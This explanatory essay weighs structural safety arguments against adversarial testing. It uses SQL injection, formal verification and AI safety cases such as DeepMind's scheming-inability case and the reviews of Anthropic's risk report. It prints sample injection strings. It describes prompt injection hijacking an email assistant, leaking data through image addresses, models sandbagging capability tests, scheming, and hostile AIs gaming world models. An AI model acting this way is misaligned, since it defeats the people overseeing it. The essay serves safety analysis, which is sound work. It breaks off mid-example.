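# When Structural Safety Arguments Count as Evidence Without Adversarial Tests

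## What structural arguments and attack tests are

A structural safety argument is a reason, based on a system's design, to think the system cannot fail in a particular way. An attack test is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. Software engineers, security teams and safety regulators rely on both, but they have disagreed for decades about how far to trust a structural argument when nobody has run an attack test.

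### Two ways to stop SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in SQL, a language of short commands. A careless page takes whatever the visitor typed, pastes it into the text of a command and sends the result to the database. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit for software security, uses the example of a page that looks up an account balance by customer name. Suppose the page puts quotation marks around the name, and the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`. The command comes out as

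```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database parses the rest as part of the command. One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row and the visitor can get everybody's balance. This is SQL injection, in which text that should have been data runs as an instruction.

One defence is a filter, which inspects the input and rejects or rewrites anything that looks like an attack. It might double every quotation mark, for instance, because SQL reads a doubled mark as an ordinary character and not as the end of the name. The other defence is a parameterised query. Here the programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

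```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database receives this first and works out the structure of the command. The name arrives separately and fills a slot that can hold only a value. A visitor who types the string above gets a search for a customer literally named `tom' or '1'='1`. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urge software makers to adopt this design throughout because it removes the whole class of flaw. They call filters "brittle" and note that attackers frequently get round them.

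Su and Wassermann's *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006) describes a shop page that lists a customer's stored credit cards of a chosen type. The page correctly doubles every quotation mark in the input. But the card type is a number, and numbers in SQL need no quotation marks, so a visitor who enters `2 OR 1=1` as the card type gets every card number in the database even though the filter works as intended. Bod (2026) traces failures of web application firewalls, which are filters that sit in front of a whole site, to a similar mismatch in which the firewall and the system behind it parse the same request differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14179* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a recent case in which a PHP database driver dropped the closing quotation mark when a quoted value contained a zero byte.

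A filter's design doesn't rule out inputs its author forgot, so testers have to attack the filter to learn how good it is. But a parameterised query is built in a way that gives them a reason to expect safety before anyone attacks it.

### The vocabulary

A *failure mode* is one specified way a system can go wrong. In the example, it is "text from a visitor runs as part of an SQL command". OWASP points out that an attacker can also replace a permitted value with someone else's, such as another customer's account number, and the application may well fetch that customer's record. This is a separate failure mode, which parameterised queries do not prevent.

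A *structural argument* is an argument that a failure mode cannot occur because of how the system is built. The programme note for the hack.lu talk *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (2024) summarises the usual structural argument for parameterised queries as "leaving no room for injections", then promises to show that injections are still possible. *Behavioural evidence* comes from watching what a system does, in tests or in use. *Red-teaming* produces this evidence deliberately, by having people or programs try to make the system fail. For security, the most important kind of red team includes an *adaptive attacker*, someone who knows the defence and changes the attack to beat it. Instead of just replaying a list of old attack strings against the shop page, an adaptive attacker might notice that the page only guards against quotation marks and look for a field where an attack needs none.

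The *specification* states precisely what the system must do, and a proof of correctness shows that the system meets it. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself establish. For a parameterised query, it includes the database's parser and the driver, the library that carries messages between the website and the database. Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, gave an arithmetical reason to keep the trusted base small. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of about p to the power N. For fifty components at 99% each, that is about 61%.

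A *safety case* gathers all this into one document, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI systems. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presumes that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise. For the website, the objective might be that no visitor can run their own SQL. The argument is the one about placeholders, the evidence might be a review of every query in the code, and the scope would name the database and the driver version.

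A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the case, such as "The search page still pastes text into its query." A general worry like "Hackers are clever" doesn't count, because it doesn't identify a step.

### What tests miss

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1972) contains the classic statement of the limits of testing, which is that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In the original text, the remark follows from a calculation about hardware, though people usually quote it as a slogan.

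Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing the circuit completely would mean trying all 2^54 pairs of inputs (about 18 quadrillion), which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. The machine will also perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box, and that the only hope lies in "taking the structure of the mechanism into account".

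The slogan is an overstatement. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, notes that when a function has a finite set of inputs, testing them all proves it correct. This works for a date field or a switch with four positions, but not for a text box.

An attacker makes the sampling problem worse. If one input in a trillion breaks a multiplier, ordinary users may never encounter it, and a long record without errors is decent evidence that they won't. But an attacker on a website chooses the input and can look for a string the filter mishandles, so that string's rarity offers little protection. The filter's correct handling of many harmless strings is therefore almost worthless as evidence about an adaptive attacker.

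### What arguments miss

A structural argument covers the system as its premises describe it, and the real system can differ. The argument for parameterised queries is about as strong as structural arguments get in everyday software, and people have still found several kinds of gaps.

The plainest limit of a structural argument is its coverage. OWASP notes that a placeholder in a database query cannot stand for a table name, a column name or the sort order. A page that lets visitors choose which column to sort by therefore needs another protection at that spot, such as a fixed list of permitted columns, because the argument about placeholders is true but doesn't apply there.

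A system's actual design may also differ from its stated one. PDO, a very common library for connecting PHP websites to databases, by default only imitates parameterised queries when the database is MySQL, by escaping the value and inserting it into the command text. In *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, hashkitten (2025) showed that the library's parser could mistake a question mark inside a visitor's column name for a placeholder and insert the value in the wrong place. The attack works only if the page also puts visitor text into the command, so a site that uses only placeholders is not vulnerable to it. Still, the premise that the command and value are sent to the database separately was false on every site with those default settings, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

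The trusted base can fail as well. Messages to PostgreSQL, another widely used database, carry their length in a four-byte field. The pgx driver for the Go programming language did not handle messages above 4 GB, so their length wrapped round to a small number. The database treated the first few bytes as the whole message and parsed the rest, which the attacker controlled, as new messages. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27304* (2024) records the flaw and the versions that fix it. Gerste's *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (2025) showed the attack working against application code that used its placeholder correctly, as the guidance recommends.

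The specification is the premise people check least, perhaps because it looks like a mere definition. Su and Wassermann gave the first formal definition of an SQL injection attack. Roughly, a query is an attack if the visitor's input does not form one complete grammatical unit of a permitted kind. They proved that their checking algorithm catches exactly the queries that meet the definition, built a tool called SQLCheck on it, and ran the tool on real web applications with attacks compiled from sources such as published security advisories. It missed none and raised no false alarms. Six years later Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), pointed out that a visitor who types `exit()` where the page expects a PIN has entered one complete grammatical unit, namely a function call. SQLCheck lets it through, and the database runs the function. An engineer could configure the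 tool to forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that the engineer would know every form to forbid. So a correct proof and a clean test record sat together on a definition that left out real attacks. (Ray and Ligatti's own definition counts any input that ends up outside a finished value, such as a number or a piece of text, as injected code. A parameterised query passes on either definition, since whatever fills the slot is a value.)

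Some systems lack the structure that a structural argument needs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this point about large language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions can make an attack harder, but it gives no reason why an attack cannot work. David C would put the safeguards outside the model, in conventional code that limits what the system can do. The standard design of this kind is the reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy.

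### How far a result should move a belief

Neither tests nor arguments fully settle whether a system is safe, so a reviewer needs to judge how far each piece of evidence should shift their opinion. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds.

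Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a website's filter has a hole, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A red team attacks the filter for a week and gets nothing through, which is a *null result*. The reviewer estimates that this team would find an existing hole 70% of the time. The chance of a null result is therefore 0.3 if there is a hole and 1 if there is none, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.3. The posterior odds are 0.3 to 1, so the probability of a hole falls from 50% to about 23%. With a weaker team that finds existing holes only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 0.9 and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

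A successful injection cannot happen on a safe site, so the denominator of the fraction is zero. One success therefore shows that the site is unsafe, however confident the reviewer was that it was safe. Failed injections cannot prove the site safe in the same way, which matches Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

The same calculation applies to structural arguments. The "result" is that competent reviewers examined the argument and found no fault, and its weight depends on how often they would also find no fault when the system is unsafe. That rate is harder to obtain than a red team's success rate, and people who disagree about structural arguments are often disagreeing about it without saying so.

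### Three answers

Some people hold that a good enough argument suffices. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, describes a long dispute between researchers who verify programs and researchers who test them, in which the verifiers quote Dijkstra to present proof as the ideal and testing as a necessary evil. Feakins and colleagues lean somewhat towards design, writing that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of its engineers' decisions, not because the test planes stayed up, though they keep tests such as bird strikes as one step among many. Others give an argument no credit until skilled attackers have tried and failed to break the system, partly because they worry about incentives. Feakins and colleagues quote Bowen and colleagues, critics of safety cases who fear that a developer need only present a compelling case and then "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that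 this misreads a practice meant to continue until the system is retired. A third approach is to have attackers test the argument's premises. On the website, they would spend less time on strings for the login box and more on the driver, the library's default settings and any page where visitor text still reaches a command. People found the pgx fault, the PDO fault and the gap in the formal definition in roughly this way, by reading parts that everyone else had taken on trust.

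## Stating the claim and checking that it is structural

Before people can attack the premises of a structural argument, they need to know exactly what the argument is meant to establish. The claim "this cannot happen by design" is rarely specific enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

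### A claim that could turn out false

Suppose an online shop announces that its design makes SQL injection impossible. A version that somebody could check might read:

> From January to June, on version 4.2 of the shop with its current database driver and settings, no visitor who can send any request to the public pages but has no staff account can make their own text run as part of an SQL command.

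This names the failure mode, the limits of the system, the attacker's powers and the period covered.

The failure mode needs a definition that settles awkward cases in advance. For example, whether `exit()` typed into a PIN field counts as injection depends on whether one uses Su and Wassermann's definition or Ray and Ligatti's. If a shop and a red team had not agreed on a definition, both could claim success.

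For ordinary software, a version number and a list of settings are nearly enough to define the limits of the system. The limits of an AI system are harder to define. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an AI application often depends on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The system in use may therefore differ from the one reviewers examined a month earlier.

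The claim covers "any request", including one of more than 4 GB, so an attack like the one on the pgx driver would refute it. The shop could restrict the claim to requests under 10 MB, which is fair if the web server rejects larger ones. If nothing enforces that limit, the shop is only assuming that attackers won't exceed it.

The period matters because programmers add pages, drivers change and attackers learn new methods. With an end date, the reviewer also knows when to ask again.

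### Why nobody can refute "you are insecure without this"

Some security claims resist this treatment however carefully people word them. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from an asymmetry much like Dijkstra's. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that one is secure. Suppose a bank warns that thieves will guess any six-character password. A correct guess would support the warning, but years without a theft would not refute it, because the bank could still say that the theft is coming. (Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.) The warning becomes falsifiable only if the bank commits to a date.

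No evidence could count against the claim "without measure X you are not secure", whatever the measure is. A counterexample would have to be a system that lacks X and will never suffer the bad outcome, and nobody can ever observe that a system will never suffer it.

The reverse claim is that X lies inside Y, which means the measure is sufficient. A single system that has the measure and suffers the attack refutes this claim.

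Weakening the claim from "necessary" to "helpful" doesn't solve the problem. If people who use a measure fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can explain this in several ways. The measure may be a backup that matters only when other protections fail. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that detecting a difference would require observing millions of users for years. Any of these explanations may be true, but if defenders can always use one of them, no evidence could refute their claim.

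Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For the shop's filter, a falsifiable claim would be: "Among shops that paste visitors' text into SQL commands, those without a filter will suffer more successful injections over the next twelve months than those with one." If the two groups suffer equally, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. Herley's example of one that isn't is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which lets someone explain the absence of any attack by saying that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

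Security measures accumulate when there is no way to reject them. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others, and security advice often treats it as necessary. Herley cites a calculation by Florêncio and colleagues for someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords. Remembering the passwords takes 4,000 bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes about 525 more (the base-2 logarithm of 100 factorial), which together is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

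Herley does not discuss red-teaming, but the argument applies to it. An attacker can refute a structural argument because it is a claim that a design is sufficient to prevent a failure mode. The rule that no system is safe until skilled attackers have tried to break it is a claim of necessity, which nobody can refute. People who insist on attack tests may still be right, but they need observable evidence for the rule, such as a count of how often attackers broke systems whose arguments had already passed careful review.

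The asymmetry also applies to formal proofs, because every security proof begins with assumptions about the attacker. Some are about what the attacker cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. A mistake in one of these leaves the system vulnerable, and a successful attack can expose it. Others are about what the attacker can do, such as read the file of scrambled passwords. A mistake here wastes money on needless defences, and no observation will reveal it. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the assumptions about what the attacker cannot do.

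*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. The definition of SQL injection evolved this way when Ray and Ligatti found attacks that an earlier definition missed. But a developer who adds an exception after every successful attack will end up with a claim that nobody can break because it covers almost nothing.

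### Worst-case substitution

A checkable claim may still depend on how some component happens to behave. *Worst-case substitution* tests for this by replacing the untrusted component with the most hostile one possible and checking whether the argument still holds.

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads incoming mail and can save drafts, but only the mail program can send a message, and only after the user clicks a button. The company claims that no message is sent without a click. To check this, a reviewer imagines replacing the language model with an expert attacker who has read the source code, knows the user's habits and wants the claim to fail. The attacker is limited only by what the surrounding system enforces, and here the system lets the attacker produce only the text of a draft. The attacker can fill the draft with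 lies or leave it blank but cannot press the button, so the company's argument still holds.

The company therefore doesn't need to test the model's behaviour to support this claim, which would hold even if training had gone badly or a stranger's email had hijacked the model through prompt injection. The reviewer checks the mail program instead. If it loads remote images whenever the user opens a draft, an attacker can put confidential text into an image's web address, and opening the draft sends that text outside the company. Whether that counts as "a message leaving" depends on how carefully the company defined the failure mode.

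Now suppose the company claims that the assistant never leaks confidential information. The hostile substitute could write a plausible reply with a customer's details hidden in the fourth paragraph, and a busy user could click "send". The claim may well be true, but it isn't structural, because it depends on the further premise that the model wouldn't do this, which only behavioural evidence can support.

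C[M] denotes a system in which M is the untrusted component and C is everything around it. A behavioural claim is that C[M] never shows failure mode F with the particular M that the company installed. A structural claim is that C[M′] never shows F for any M′ that fits in the same slot. The structural claim implies the behavioural one. Testing M adds almost no evidence for the structural claim, because M is only one of the components that fit the slot.

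Security engineers routinely reason this way. Those who analyse encrypted messaging, for example, assume that the attacker controls the whole network and can read, drop or forge anything sent over it.

A reviewer can get the check wrong by replacing components one at a time. If a second language model screens the assistant's drafts, the reviewer has to replace both with hostile versions at once and let them cooperate, particularly if they are copies of the same model. It is also a mistake to assume that a hostile component will stay confined. A hostile program inside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) may escape through a flaw in the sandbox, so the sandbox is part of the trusted base. A claim that a system *will* do something nearly always fails the check, because a hostile component can refuse. If a language model is the only thing that triggers a hospital alarm,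 no structural argument shows that the alarm will sound.

### Rice's theorem

A structural claim covers every possible substitute, so it can seem impossible to prove. People who doubt such claims can be proved often cite a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. He proved that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

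The proof relies on an earlier result, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the word "fire". For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether any given P stops, which the earlier result shows is impossible.

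This rules out a procedure that handles every program, but it leaves room for a proof about one program. Consider a heating controller whose last step is

```
output = min(max(request, 0), 60)
```

The inner part is never below 0, and taking the smaller of that and 60 gives something between 0 and 60. So the output always stays in that range, even if the request comes from a neural network that nobody understands. (The request does have to be a number. Many programming languages have a special "not a number" value, which can slip through comparisons like these, so a careful proof would deal with it.)

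Engineers work around Rice's theorem by using a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe, and rejects all others. This means some safe programs will be rejected, and programmers then rewrite them in a form the checker can prove safe.

One result in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that an unsafe input is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none. Like Rice's theorem, the result is about the hardest cases. It also assumes a system flexible enough to reproduce any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs. The last line of the heating controller is an easy case, however complicated the network that feeds it. Among other ways forward, Yao suggests limiting a system's expressive power until verification becomes feasible.

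These results are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to train a large network first and prove it safe afterwards. Nobody built the network to be provable, so there may be no proof short enough to find.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want structural arguments for very powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes running an AI's software only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. Finding the proof might take an enormously intelligent AI, but a simple program can check it, so nobody has to understand or trust the AI that found it.

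Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The proof may show only that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

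Suppose an AI designs a braking controller for a train travelling at 40 metres per second. The world model might put the brakes' deceleration between 0.7 and 1.3 metres per second squared. The specification is that the train never hits a stationary obstacle. A train at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop, which is 1,143 metres with the weakest brakes in the range. A controller that starts braking 1,200 metres from an obstacle therefore meets the specification, but one that waits until 1,000 metres does not.

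Worst-case substitution works well here, up to a point. A hostile AI can design any controller it likes, but the railway will install only one that has a valid proof (assuming the proof checker works). But the guarantee holds only for the world in the model. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 0.5, the train needs 1,600 metres and the proof no longer applies. A hostile AI would look for such gaps and choose, from the controllers that pass, the one that does the most damage where the model is wrong.

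Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model. A proof is about symbols, and only measurement can show that a real train matches them. The AI threats that worry people most involve biology and human society, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of what it could do in any human body. Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which are often very hard to measure. Proofs about machines are also harder for recipients to verify than proofs about software, which they can check against the code. Someone who receives a train has to inspect the brakes, and keep inspecting them as they wear.

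Defenders of the framework reply that a model can overstate the range of possibilities, as the train model does with its brakes, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple, safe backup if events depart from the model.

But a wider range makes the system less useful. If the railway allowed for a deceleration as low as 0.1, the train would have to start braking 8 kilometres away. The replies seem good enough for trains, pipes and power stations, where engineers can defend a range with measurements. For a claim like "this AI will not harm humanity", Dickson looks right, because nobody has a defensible range for how societies respond to a powerful AI. Writing the specification is also hard, as people who verify ordinary software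 have found.

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million in funding and aims to show that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. Its theory teams are designing languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. In September 2026, some of these projects had closed, others were running, and ARIA was inviting applications for work on cybersecurity. Verifying AI systems themselves against such models remained a later step.

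Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, since software already consists of symbols and much of Dickson's case concerns things outside software. The plan to have AI agents do the modelling needs more care. A hostile agent that writes the world model can leave out the route to harm, and its proofs will then pass every check. The argument still holds under substitution only if someone other than the untrusted AI vouches for the model and the specification.

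### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose another approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. The system would have no goals of its own, and therefore no reason to deceive anyone.

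Some of this can follow from the design. Builders can cut the system off from the internet, erase its memory between questions and allow it to output only a number. These restrictions still apply if a different system is substituted. If each answer is a probability to two decimal places, there are 101 possible answers, so even a hostile substitute can pass on at most 6.7 bits per answer (the base-2 logarithm of 101), which is less than one letter of ordinary computer text.

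A hostile substitute can still give a false number. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. A guardrail with goals of its own could let a harmful action through just by answering 0.00 for that action.

So the guardrail's safety depends on the absence of goals, which restricting its output does not guarantee. Bengio and colleagues base their case for this absence on the training objective. They would train the network to give each answer the probability that correct reasoning from the data assigns to it. That probability depends on the question and the data, not on what people later do with the answer. A perfectly trained network would have no room for a preference about outcomes. But real training is never perfect, and the objective alone does not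 determine whether the remaining errors are random or lean towards some result. Bengio and colleagues recognise that goals could emerge unintentionally and discuss ways to prevent this.

The absence of goals is therefore a hoped-for result of training, with some theoretical support. Based on that theory, testers could ask the same factual question in settings where the answer has very different consequences, and see whether the probability changes.

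### Arguments from inability

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues present Google DeepMind's safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is based on what the model can do. They argue that the model is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their first premise is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is operating. Their second premise, which rests on tests, is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

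The headline claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". This is a partial worst-case substitution, in which the model has hostile goals but only the abilities that the tests measured. The argument would fail under a full substitution, in which the model had every ability that the attack requires. Even the partial version gives a reason to doubt the test results, because a model with hostile goals might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities.

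*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports an external review of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was only research.

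Many of the reviewers' complaints are about the wording of the claim. The case does not define severe harm. It leaves open whether "the model" includes the tools and memory it is used with, and whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It covers the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers note that it gives no measurable criterion for when it would stop being valid sooner. Meanwhile, the developer is working hard to improve planning and awareness of context because they make a model more useful, but these abilities could also undermine the case.

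The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind supports this premise by comparison with human employees, who supposedly cannot cause severe harm under ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally good at evading it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the ordinary controls even though nobody at the company was hiding anything.

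How much this proves depends on the definition of severe harm, which DeepMind left out. The reviewers had to set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike case meets this threshold, but Knight Capital does not. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity", and by that standard even CrowdStrike may not qualify. Both cases were also accidents. They show that a single change can do great damage without stealth, though a model causing such damage deliberately might need some stealth to make its sabotage look like a mistake. The premise is doubtful as written, but a narrower version might hold.

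The reviewers also found that the tests supported less than you would expect from how many there were. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests follow the same pattern: the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model does badly on tasks like these, and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

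The reviewers' most general complaint is that DeepMind doesn't explain why behavioural tests should be enough. Engineers in other safety-critical industries combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and scrutiny of the design. They often aim for a probability of around one in a billion for the most dangerous failures, and the reviewers say no known method can establish that by testing a system from the outside. It is reasonable to look for evidence in behavioural tests, because DeepMind's claim is about behaviour, but the case also needs an argument that the tests would have caught a model with the dangerous abilities.

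Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies partly on a similar argument. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes other claims about the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They gave limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

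Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A judgement that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment. It also runs some of its models in sandboxes, and an argument based on a sandbox could still hold for a much more capable model, at least for the failure modes that the sandbox blocks. But METR's reviewers did not base their conclusion mainly on safeguards of that kind, so someone will have to repeat the judgement for each stronger model.

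## What machine-checked proofs cover and where verified software failed

Sandboxes, mail programs and database drivers are software, so a structural claim about one of them holds only if the software does what its developers intended. In formal verification, engineers try to prove that it does and have a computer check the proof. These proofs are the strongest structural arguments available for software, and researchers have spent fifteen years looking for faults in the verified programs.

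### From specification to running program

Verification starts with a specification. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a routine that computes square roots. Before the routine runs, its input x must be at least 0. Afterwards, the result r must be at least 0 and satisfy |r² − x| ≤ ε, where ε is the precision the caller asked for. A routine could take a week to compute each root and still meet this specification, because the specification doesn't limit running time.

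Someone then writes the code and constructs a proof that it meets the specification. The proof combines facts about single instructions using rules of logic. One rule covers two pieces of code that run in sequence:

```
from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, infer {P} A; B {R}
```

The notation {P} A {Q} means that if P is true before A runs, Q is true afterwards. Suppose A sets x to the absolute value of a number y, and B is the square-root routine. After A, x is at least 0, as B requires, so A followed by B gives a number whose square is within ε of |y|. A proof about a real program has too many of these steps for a person to check reliably, so software called a proof checker confirms that each step follows the rules.

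A compiler translates the code that a proof covers into machine instructions, a processor executes them, and other code, usually unverified, passes data in and out. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term *verification boundary* for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them.

### What the seL4 proofs establish and assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. It has about 10,000 lines of verified code, and Huang and colleagues put the effort at about 31 person-years.

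The seL4 developers describe several layers of proof, though not every version of seL4 has all of them. The first shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what the specification requires, which also rules out buffer overflows and several other common programming errors. The second shows that a kernel meeting the specification prevents one application from changing another's data without permission, blocking its access to resources or learning its secrets, provided that whoever set up the system assigned permissions correctly. For some processors, automatic tools also prove that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

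seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what could still go wrong:

- The handwritten assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, has to be correct.
- The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- The kernel has to manage the processor's caches and address translation correctly, which it does in that same assembly code.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have to leave the kernel in the right starting state.
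- The developers have to have identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally. The proof checker does not force this list to be complete.
- Devices that read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, have to be absent or well behaved.
- Secrets may still leak through channels that are missing from the hardware model, such as the time an operation takes.

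The proofs also assume that the logic is consistent and that the checker checked them correctly. The developers think readers should worry first about the listed assumptions, because they are "much more likely to cause problems".

For example, if a network card can write to memory directly, a hostile driver can use it to overwrite the kernel, and the kernel's 10,000 lines of correct code cannot prevent this.

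In *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the developers explain that the proof fails if a required proof or assumption is missing. Every C function in the file they verify therefore has a proof, has an explicit assumption or never runs as part of the kernel.

The developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009, despite hundreds of tests on every code change and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is their own count, but outsiders who looked for faults in other verified software found a similar pattern.

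### Random programs against compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that executable had probably made a mistake.

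The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which anything may happen, and 52 cases where the compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith had to keep these from affecting the checksum, because otherwise two correct compilers could produce different results.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing.

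One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. The theorem is that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program has no undefined behaviour, then the compiled version behaves as the source code says it should. Yet CompCert got this function wrong:

```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

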